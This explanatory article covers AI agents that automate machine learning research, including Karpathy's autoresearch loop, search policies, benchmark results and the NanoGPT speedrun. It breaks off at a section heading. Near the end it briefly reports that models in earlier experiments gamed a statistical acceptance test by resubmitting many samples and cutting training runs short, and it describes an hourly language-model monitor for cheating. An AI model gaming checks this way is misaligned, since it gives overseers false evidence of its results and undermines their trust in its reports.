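# Automated machine learning research by AI agents: self-play, benchmark generation and scaling-law analysis

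## What does it mean for an AI agent to do machine learning research?

Automated machine learning research is the use of AI systems to build and study other AI systems. In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behavior from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers write code that trains these models, run experiments with them and publish what they find. For a long time, software could automate only a few narrow steps of this work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the training code, start it, read the score and choose the next change. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a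 few days.

### One ordinary study

Training a small language model to imitate Shakespeare is a classic exercise that takes only a few minutes, and *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggested it as a starting point for an automated researcher. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next character. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers that start at random values. The training code feeds the model some text, measures how badly it predicted, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have helped, and repeats this thousands of times. One complete execution of the code is called a training run, and it produces one trained model with its score.

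The usual measure of error is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of characters, $x_t$ is the character at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. A lower loss is better. A model that gave 65 possible characters equal probability would have a loss of log 65, about 4.17, and one that always gave the right character a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39. But a model can also lower its loss by memorizing its training text, so the researcher keeps some of the plays out of training and computes the loss on those. Researchers use this validation loss to choose between versions.

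Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model with more layers predicts better. The number of layers is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone fixes before training, like the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) or the batch size (how much text the model sees per step). The researcher trains one model with six layers and another with eight, and the validation loss falls from 1.48 to 1.46. Because the parameters start at random, two runs of identical code end with slightly different scores, a variation known as seed noise. If six-layer models differ among themselves by 0.02, the researcher has to repeat both versions several times before concluding that the extra layers helped. If the learning rate changed along with the number of layers, the study also needs an ablation, in which the researcher removes one of the two changes, retrains, and checks whether the gain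 remains.

After thirty such changes, the researcher has kept whichever version scored best, but the scores are noisy, so the best one is partly due to luck. The researcher therefore runs a hidden test, a final measurement made once on data that played no part in any earlier choice, and then writes up the results.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers about their jobs, and the researchers described much the same loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation, though both were crucial. A system that writes and runs code well therefore takes the slowest, though not necessarily the most difficult, part of the job off researchers' hands.

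### Agents, harnesses and human direction

An agent, in this field, is a language model that acts in a loop. It edits files, runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. The model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into actions, returns the results, stores notes and enforces limits on time and money. (Many papers call it a scaffold.)

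An agent's score on a test of machine learning research depends on both its model and its harness, and the harness can matter as much as the model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached at least a bronze medal in 0.8% of competitions with one harness, 4.4% with a second and 8.7% with a third. The two weaker harnesses were general-purpose, and in them the model tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although its instructions were to use the full 24 hours. In one of them it often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The best harness, AIDE, was built for Kaggle and kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out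 or it had produced 500 candidate solutions.

Reports of agents working "with little human direction" need similar care, because a person can direct a study by setting the goal, choosing the metric or judging the result. In MLE-bench, the competition hosts had already chosen the problem and the metric, and code graded the result, so the agent controlled only the work in between. Lu and colleagues' system chose its own research ideas and passed its finished papers to an automated reviewer, but people supplied the broad direction and working training code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more to the agents, giving them the central question of an unpublished paper and six days to answer it. That paper's authors graded the outcome. The team still stepped in three times, to repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day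 and ask for a more readable draft.

Everyday use inside companies involves more human steering than that. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. An agent that needs a correction partway through a task of several hours rates 4 at most.

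### Six phases of research work

The scale is part of Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks in the work of a frontier AI company, grouped into six phases. Economists who study automation often rely on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI made its own list because O\*NET's entries for computer researchers are too vague to show what AI has taken over.

| Phase | What it covers | In the Shakespeare study |
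|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judging that depth is worth studying |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Choosing which depths to compare, and how many repeats |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the training code, setting some plays aside |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Starting the runs and restarting one that crashed |
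| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Comparing losses and checking them against seed noise |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing up |

Tuning hyperparameters and speeding up training code repeat the build, run and analyze phases toward a goal that someone has already set, while answering an open research question takes all six phases. Self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself or on problems that a copy sets, takes the most work in the build phase. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Creating one starts in the design phase, because its maker must first decide what counts as a good answer. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data or computing power. Fitting one is mostly analysis, although deciding which runs are worth paying for is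 design.

OpenAI used the same phases to classify the text its coding agents produced for its researchers during 2026. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Volume of text is a crude measure, because a decision to drop a project can be written in one sentence, while coding the project takes thousands of lines. Still, the pattern fits OpenAI's own account, in which people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

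### Fixed-metric and open-ended tasks

Most disagreements about automated research come down to a difference between two kinds of task. In a fixed-metric task, someone has set the goal and an automatic score in advance. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, write the usual form of such a task as a search for

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} h(m)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of valid programs and $h$ is the score on a validation set. The agent tries a program, measures $h$ and keeps what works. In an open-ended task no one supplies $h$, and the agent must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer. "Get the validation loss of the Shakespeare model below 1.40 in ten minutes of training" is a fixed-metric task. "Why do deeper models pick up rare words sooner?" (if they do) is open-ended. It calls for rival explanations, experiments that can tell them apart,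 and some sense of when the evidence is enough.

Fixed-score and open-ended tasks overlap, since an agent may need a new idea to raise a fixed score and some benchmarks require one, but they produce very different evidence. Automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap, but it covers only work that a number can capture. It also allows metric gaming, where an agent raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Open-ended work needs human judges, who are slow and often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

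Their own experiment shows how much the two abilities can differ. The agents, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering, from literature search to hundreds of experiments, but the human authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

Researchers disagree about whether this matters for the pace of AI, and the experimental results so far are consistent with either view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that it may matter less than it seems. He thinks the field advances mostly when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and repair it, and only rarely through an insight such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, agents that are good at well-specified work could advance AI considerably without much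 originality. Kirgis and colleagues answer that no amount of optimizing for a better score will teach an agent to choose its hypotheses or to recognize that an approach has failed. But they say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research, and Clark concedes that it is unclear how much of research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate.

### From search spaces to code

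Automation in machine learning began with hyperparameter search. A person lists the settings and their allowed values, and a program trains models with different combinations and keeps the best. For example, three depths, four learning rates and three batch sizes make 36 combinations. The simplest programs try all of them, while more advanced ones use the scores so far to choose which to try next. Neural architecture search extended the idea to the model's structure, such as the kinds of layers and the connections between them.

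In both cases, people had defined the search space. A program that searches 36 combinations will never discover that the data contain an error or that the model should be learning something else. Chen and colleagues write that such methods cannot readily introduce new algorithms or modify a complete training system. They were also awkward to use. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional tools often needed predefined workflows or manual tuning by experts, particularly when a dataset mixed formats such as text, images and tables.

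Language-model agents can go beyond a predefined search space because they edit code, which can express any change a programmer could make. The early results described here are from 2024 and are now out of date. The AI Scientist, released by Lu and colleagues in August, proposed an idea, checked it against published work, changed the training code, ran up to five rounds of experiments and wrote a paper, at a cost of less than $15 per paper. Some papers passed the bar for a top conference, but only according to the project's own automated reviewer. In a trial on real submissions, that reviewer accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench in October. The best agent they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE harness, won medals in 16.9% of competitions, or 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each. The agents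 planned badly. They overloaded their machines, and when GPT-4o had a second graphics processor, the researchers found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use it.

In RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR released in November 2024, agents and human experts worked on the same seven research-engineering problems under the same time limits. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The agents gained little from extra time, and the experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours in total.

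Scores have since risen steeply. On MLE-bench, a Gemini 3 agent had reached 64.4% by February 2026, according to Clark, and in November a system from Chen and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University won medals in 70.7% of competitions within 24 hours and 76.0% within 48. These figures are more useful for comparing agents with one another than with people, because the human entrants competed years ago with older tools and, as Fang and colleagues object, the benchmark gives agents data that has already been prepared.

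Anthropic asks each new model to make the training code of a small language model run as fast as possible on ordinary processors, a test that doesn't rely on old leaderboards. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, also from 2026, gives an agent the similar job of editing the training code of one small transformer in a short loop.

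## How does an agent improve training code by running experiments?

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released Autoresearch in March 2026. VentureBeat put its length at 630 lines of code. One file prepares the training text and scores the finished model, and the agent may not change it. The agent edits a second file, which holds the training code. It may change anything there, including the layers, the batch size, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters at each step. The person running the project edits a third file, which contains instructions in plain English.

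A walkthrough by VibeCodeHQ describes the procedure in the instruction file, which goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the files and runs the unmodified training code once to get a baseline score.
2. It makes a single change to the training code and saves that version.
3. It trains a model for five minutes.
4. It reads the validation loss and the memory use from the log and adds them to a table of results.
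5. If the loss fell, the changed code becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent restores the previous version.
6. It returns to step 2 and continues until someone stops it.

Locking the scoring file rules out the simplest form of metric gaming.

### Bits per byte and the five-minute limit

The Shakespeare model in the previous section predicted single characters, but most language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This makes the average loss per token a poor basis for comparison. A model with a larger vocabulary tends to have longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Autoresearch therefore divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store text (an ordinary English letter takes one byte):

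$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{B}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the validation text and $B$ is its number of bytes. Suppose one model averages four bytes per token with a loss of 4.0 bits per token, while another averages five bytes per token with a loss of 4.8 bits. The second model has the higher loss per token but the better score, 0.96 bits per byte against 1.00.

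The five-minute limit makes architectures comparable in another way. If every model trained for the same number of steps, a larger one would use more computing time because each step takes longer. With a fixed time, a slower design completes fewer steps, so it has to learn more from each one to match a faster design.

But the limit also biases the search toward whatever learns fastest in five minutes on one machine. Karpathy's default model has eight layers and runs on an H100, a powerful data-center chip. The New Guard tried autoresearch on a graphics card with less than a third of the memory. A four-layer model completed 2,215 training steps on that card and scored 1.141, while a six-layer model with a different batch size completed only 513 and scored 1.197. Another user, who ran the loop overnight on a Mac Mini, reported that "the model got better by getting simpler." Scores from different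 machines are therefore not comparable, and anyone who wants to use a change in longer training has to retest it at that scale.

### What the loop found

In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the agent lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a drop of 2.8%. When a user asked whether anyone would notice the difference, Karpathy replied that the aim was better performance for the same amount of compute, and that the gains were substantial by that measure.

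In a longer run, Karpathy left the agent to work on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, of which around 20 helped and could be combined. He then applied those 20 to a 24-layer model and measured how long it took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on code he had already tuned by hand. This is more convincing than the drop in validation loss alone, because improvements that were only luck on the small model would probably not have carried over to one twice as deep.

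Fewer than 3% of the attempts succeeded, and most of those were repairs or adjustments. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists several. The attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction, lacked a scaling factor. One group of parameters, the value embeddings, had no regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. Some layers could look back over too little text. The optimizer's settings for averaging over past steps were off. All four were known techniques that the code had left out or set badly, but Karpathy had missed the first two despite two decades of doing this work by hand.

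Critics quoted in Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) objected that Karpathy's method was AutoML, an older kind of automated search, under a new name. Karpathy answered that his agent writes its own code, learns from its earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. In practice, it makes limited use of these abilities. Backlist reports that autoresearch and two commercial coding agents mostly tuned hyperparameters on NanoGPT-Bench, which is based on months of human work on a small language model, and recovered 9.3% of the human progress.

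### Search policies and operators

Autoresearch always builds on its best version so far, but an agent could also return to an older script, or start again from nothing. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe such agents as a combination of a search policy, which picks the script to work on next, and a set of operators, which produce new scripts from old ones. Most operators are prompts to the language model:

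- *Draft* asks for a new script from scratch.
- *Debug* asks for a repair, given the error message from a script that crashed.
- *Improve* asks for one measurable change to a script that works.
- *Crossover* asks for a combination of two scripts.

Another operator, memory, selects which past results go into the prompt. AIDE, the harness that did best in the original MLE-bench tests, writes a few draft scripts, fixes the ones that crash, and then repeatedly improves whichever script has the highest validation score.

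A small example shows how policies differ. Suppose an agent is building an image classifier. It has written three drafts, A, B and C, and has improved A in two different ways. The numbers are validation accuracies:

```
start
├── A   0.70
│   ├── A1  0.72
│   └── A2  0.71
├── B   0.66
└── C   0.20
```

A greedy policy picks A1 because it has the highest score. If A's approach has nearly reached its limit and B's has not, the agent will spend its time on smaller and smaller gains from A and never find out that B had more room to improve.

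Monte Carlo tree search gives a bonus to branches that the agent has tried less often. Starting at the top of the tree, it moves to the branch $v$ with the largest value of

$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average score of the scripts in that branch, $N(v)$ is how many there are, and $N(u)$ is the total under the parent $u$. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the policy favors exploration. Branch A has three scripts with an average of 0.71, branch B has one, and the whole tree has five. With $c = 0.25$, A gets 0.71 + 0.18 = 0.89 and B gets 0.66 + 0.32 = 0.98, so the agent improves B. With $c = 0$ there is no bonus, and it stays with A. (Toledo and colleagues first rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, which leads to the same choices here.)

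An evolutionary policy keeps a population of scripts and picks parents at random, with better scripts more likely to be chosen. If the population were these five, A1 would have about a one-in-four chance of being picked, and B only slightly less. The agent might improve B, or use crossover to put B's image preparation into A1. The new script would then replace C, the weakest.

### Operators mattered more than the search policy

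Toledo and colleagues tested the policies and operators separately on MLE-bench lite, which contains 22 of the benchmark's competitions. Each attempt had 24 hours and one graphics processor, and most of the experiments used DeepSeek R1, an open model from 2025. They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with tree search or evolution, which hardly changed the medal rate. Removing AIDE's memory also made little difference.

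They then rewrote the operators. The new prompts called for simple solutions at first and more elaborate ones only after a script had several descendants. When drafting or improving, the model's input included only earlier attempts that started from the same script, which encouraged it to try something different. When debugging, the input included the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that the model would not keep undoing and redoing the same fix. The prompts also encouraged longer reasoning, and the model's output roughly doubled.

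Tree search with the new operators was the best combination, raising the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. Greedy search with the same operators reached 45.5%, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from the operators. An agent can explore widely only if its prompts produce substantially different scripts. Later systems have changed the operators further. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent called MLE-STAR starts with a web search because language models tend to fall back on familiar, outdated methods. It then uses ablations to decide which part of the code to refine.

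The study's largest effect came from the computing environment rather than either component. When Toledo and colleagues ran the old AIDE agent in their own environment, with the same OpenAI model that Chan and colleagues had used, its medal rate rose from 35.2% to 45.9%. Comparisons between agents from different laboratories can therefore be badly misleading, even when the agents use the same model. Choosing the final script by its hidden-test score instead of its validation score, which no real agent can do, would also have added at least nine percentage points.

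### Does broader exploration help?

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these differences in infrastructure by giving six agents the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and system for running experiments. The agents differed only in how they chose, proposed and remembered changes. The 18 tasks covered problems such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. For each task, an agent had 100 experiments to improve working research code, and the team repeated every attempt three times. The score is the improvement on a hidden test as a share of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10.

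| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of results | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy, one line of changes | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Improves the best script, repairs failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas that do not learn from one another | 0.132 |
| AIRA (Toledo and colleagues' agent) | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

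The simplest policy nearly tied with the most complicated one. AIRA's last place is harder to interpret because Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor and supporting tools to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt some agents more than others.

Scores also differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task about measuring privacy leaks, autoresearch scored 0.575 and the evolutionary agent 0.032. On a task about learning from unlabeled images, autoresearch scored 0.003 and the evolutionary agent 0.093. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small edits help, because the agent can add them one at a time. When few edits help, it stops improving because it discards every change that doesn't immediately raise the score, including some that might have helped after a second change. They built an agent that searches greedily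 until it stops improving and then explores several branches, and it scored 0.208. That result fits their explanation, but they tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the explanation, and its lead is small compared with the variation between repeated attempts.

The team measured breadth directly by converting each version of the code into a list of numbers, with similar programs getting similar lists. The variety of solutions an agent tried had almost no relation to its final score (a correlation of 0.01). Runs that moved farther from the original code did slightly better (0.12), as did runs whose changes kept to a few directions. These relationships are weak and come from pooling tasks with very different room for improvement. They give little support to the idea that an agent should try as many different things as possible.

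Better evidence supports keeping a few alternatives available. *GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) replaced autoresearch's single best version with a small population and left the rest of the setup unchanged. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, chose which versions to modify based on how much their earlier descendants had improved, with a bonus for neglected or unusual versions. One place in the population was reserved for a version that used little memory, and another for one that differed from the rest. After 100 experiments, the ordinary loop had reached 0.98232 bits per byte, with no progress in the last 50. Three versions of GEAR reached 0.98001, 0.97914 and 0.97658 and were still improving near the end.

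One sequence of experiments shows how keeping a population of versions helped. Early in the best run, the agent added a ninth layer and the score got worse, because the larger model could not take enough training steps in five minutes. GEAR kept that version anyway. Much later, the agent found that halving the batch size helped, returned to the nine-layer idea with smaller batches, and it worked. Adding a tenth layer then helped too. The ordinary loop also got nine layers to work eventually, but both of its attempts at ten failed.

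Crossovers in GEAR also succeeded more often when ordinary code enforced the rules than when the agent received them as written instructions. With written instructions, the agent combined the same two parents in 28 of 29 crossovers, and only 14% of those crossovers produced a script good enough to join the population, compared with 71% when code enforced the rules. In the best version, the agent could also rewrite this code, and it did so six times, each time after noticing that the code had proposed a pointless combination.

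But Jeddi and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed or the order in which the agent happened to try ideas. Karpathy's overnight run used the ordinary loop under the same time limit and ended at 0.9697, lower than any version of GEAR. That run started by applying discoveries from an earlier run, which suggests that starting with good ideas can help more than a better search policy.

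An agent can also search more widely by skipping experiments that are unlikely to succeed. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of scripts with a description of the data and asked which script would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it did worse when it had to rank longer lists. Filtering experiments this way still helped. An agent that proposed many changes and ran only the most promising reached good solutions six times faster than a standard agent and finished with scores 6% higher.

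### Training agents on generated research tasks

All these systems use an already trained language model and change only the software around it. Researchers can also train the model itself for this kind of work, but training data is a problem because published papers and code show the finished result and leave out the failed experiments and debugging that an agent needs to learn from. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had a stronger model, GPT-5, create research tasks and then recorded how it worked on them.

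GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables. For each topic it wrote a task and named a suitable dataset, and a program searched for a matching one on Hugging Face, a public website for models and data. The search eliminated 86 topics. GPT-5 then wrote starting code and a scoring script for the rest, and tried to complete each task itself. If something broke, it either repaired the code using the error message or rewrote it from scratch. Combining the two worked better than repair alone, which tended to preserve a flawed design, or rewriting alone, which threw away useful work. In the end, 555 tasks ran from start to finish.

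GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, which produced about 34,000 complete records of its reasoning, commands and results. Cai and colleagues kept the 17,000 best, and in their comparisons it worked best to keep only records in which GPT-5 had beaten the starting code. They used these to train smaller models from the Qwen3 family to imitate it, by minimizing

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})$$

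where $\pi_\theta$ is the smaller model, $h_t$ is GPT-5's reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it took and $o_{\le t}$ is everything it had seen by then. This is the ordinary language-model loss, applied to the next step of an experiment instead of the next character of a play.

The training helped at all three model sizes. On MLGym, a set of machine learning tasks with an environment for running agents, average scores rose by 6% to 9%. The gains were larger on MLAgentBench, an older benchmark whose code and scoring differ from those of the training tasks. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 0.13 to 0.42 there on a normalized scale. Results varied considerably across repeated tests, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The trained models also proposed better settings on their first attempt at autoresearch, improving bits per byte by 5% over untrained ones.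 Cai and colleagues found that untrained models mostly failed by repeating the same ineffective edits until they ran out of attempts. Trained models usually escaped such loops, and their most common failure was submitting a result in the wrong format.

Imitation of this kind teaches a model to run and debug experiments, but not necessarily to look for better ideas than its teacher had. GPT-5 never beat the starting code on 195 of the 555 tasks, so the students had no successful attempts to copy there. Cai and colleagues propose reinforcement learning next, with a model trying the tasks itself and learning from its scores. The scoring scripts would then need closer checking, because GPT-5 wrote them and the automatic check confirmed only that each task ran and returned a number.

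## How well do agents tune hyperparameters and optimizers?

Agents seem well suited to hyperparameter tuning, because they get a score after every run and patience often matters more than insight. Most of the changes that helped in Karpathy's autoresearch were better values for existing settings. But it is hard to tell whether a tuned model is actually better, and human researchers have often got this wrong. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and the inventors of rival optimizers have usually reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten rivals against a carefully tuned AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, and none was more than 1.4 times as fast.

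### What a sound study needs

Weak baselines explain much of the difference. If researchers tune a new method for weeks but copy the old method's settings from an earlier paper, the new method will usually perform better. Wen and colleagues took a widely used set of AdamW settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate. A model with 100 million parameters then trained up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most inventors had reported for new optimizers.

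Comparing two optimizers at the same settings can be unfair because each may need different ones. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for a similar optimizer called Lion, so any shared value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. A researcher who changes the optimizer therefore has to tune the other settings again. Wen and colleagues did this by coordinate descent, tuning one hyperparameter at a time while holding the rest fixed and repeating the cycle until nothing improved.

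They also compared models only at the end of training, because an optimizer that is behind halfway through may finish ahead. Training code usually lowers the learning rate toward the end, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times during that phase.

Seed noise is the other difficulty. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, trained the same small language model ten times with 1,440 steps and ten times with 1,410. The average validation loss was 3.27941 with the longer training and 3.28316 with the shorter, and the individual runs varied with standard deviations of 0.00145 and 0.00093. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages is its standard error:

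$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.00145^2}{10}+\frac{0.00093^2}{10}} \approx 0.0005$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of each set of runs and $n$ is the number of runs in each set. The observed difference of 0.00375 is about seven times the standard error, so the thirty steps clearly mattered. Many useful changes produce much smaller differences. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013, a researcher needs about 14 runs of each version before an improvement of 0.001 is twice its standard error.

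Ablations also need repeating, because a component that helped the original recipe may do nothing after three later changes. A researcher who never removes anything ends up with a complicated recipe in which some parts do harm.

### Agents against classical search programs

Classical hyperparameter search programs remain a strong baseline for agents. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared these programs with agents on the autoresearch task. Every method had 24 hours of training time, and the team repeated each search three times. The classical programs, among them TPE and CMA-ES, could change 14 settings within fixed ranges. TPE estimates which values are typical of good runs and which are typical of bad ones, and proposes more of the former. CMA-ES draws settings at random from a distribution around its current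 best guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the settings that scored well.

| Method | Best bits per byte (mean) | Runs that failed for lack of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, free to edit the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free to edit the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
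| Qwen3.5-27B, limited to the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

All of them started from about 0.991, so the agent that could only choose among the 14 settings hardly improved on the original code. It settled on a narrow range of values early and did worse than random search. Being able to edit the code helped, and so did using a stronger model. With both, Opus 4.6 and TPE look tied. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 still fell short, but the difference is only 0.0002, and repeated searches with either method varied by about ten times as much. The comparison leaves out the time the language models spent generating text.

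The hybrid in the first row did best. CMA-ES proposed settings on every trial, and on 30% of trials the language model was given the proposal, along with the position and shape of the cloud, and could replace it with its own. The hybrid reached 0.9766 even with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues think that language models contain a lot of knowledge about training but are poor at tracking the results of earlier trials, which a classical program records exactly. Consistent with this, two other methods that relied on Qwen3.5-27B ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, although the model had access to every earlier failure.

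### 153 runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The original track measures training time on eight H100 chips, and competitors may change almost anything about the training. A newer track counts training steps and fixes the model and the data, so competitors can change only the optimizer, the initial parameter values, and related settings such as the learning-rate schedule.

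Agents did badly on this kind of work in 2025. Zhao et al. found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. The largest public test since then is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, released in August 2026. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer track. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. It started with working code that reached the target in 3,290 steps and with the information that a better method existed. The latest human entry, which the contest had not yet accepted, took 2,600 steps.

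Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps. As a share of the gap between the starting code and the human record, that is

$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600}=\frac{564}{690}\approx 81.7\%$$

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the other scores, including these:

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Steps after 24 hours | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
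| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3,100 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 3,120 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

The final scores exaggerate Fable 5's lead over Opus 5, because Fable 5 ran three times as long. After 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead, and two runs of the same model in the same harness typically differed by about 54 steps at that point. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the scores are best results rather than averages. Still, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by luck. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared the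 best runs at equal time, number of experiments or amount of generated text.

### How the acceptance test works

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, on seeds it could not change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe with no real advantage would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

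That figure shows how noisy Prime Intellect took the training to be. If the average of eight runs follows a normal distribution, it falls more than 3.09 standard errors below its true value once in a thousand times, so

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{0.00141}{3.09}\approx 0.00046,\qquad s=\text{SE}\times\sqrt{8}\approx 0.0013$$

where $s$ is the seed noise of a single run. djdumpling's measurements of 0.0009 and 0.0015, on the original track, are close to this.

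The margin in Prime Intellect's rule raised the baseline from the 3,250 steps the contest had accepted to 3,290 for the same code. The rule doesn't remove luck entirely, because an agent can submit many recipes. If a hundred recipes all had a true loss of exactly 3.28 and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 10%. Since the margin added about 40 steps to the baseline, a lucky pass would probably improve a record by a few dozen steps at most. That matters little for Fable 5, which saved 564 steps, but luck could account for much of the 56 steps GPT-5.5 saved.

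Prime Intellect fixed the seeds and the number of runs because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test and stopped training runs too early. This time, a separate language model checked every agent hourly. After hundreds of reports with no cheating, the company switched off this monitor and checked the results itself.

### Why some models did better

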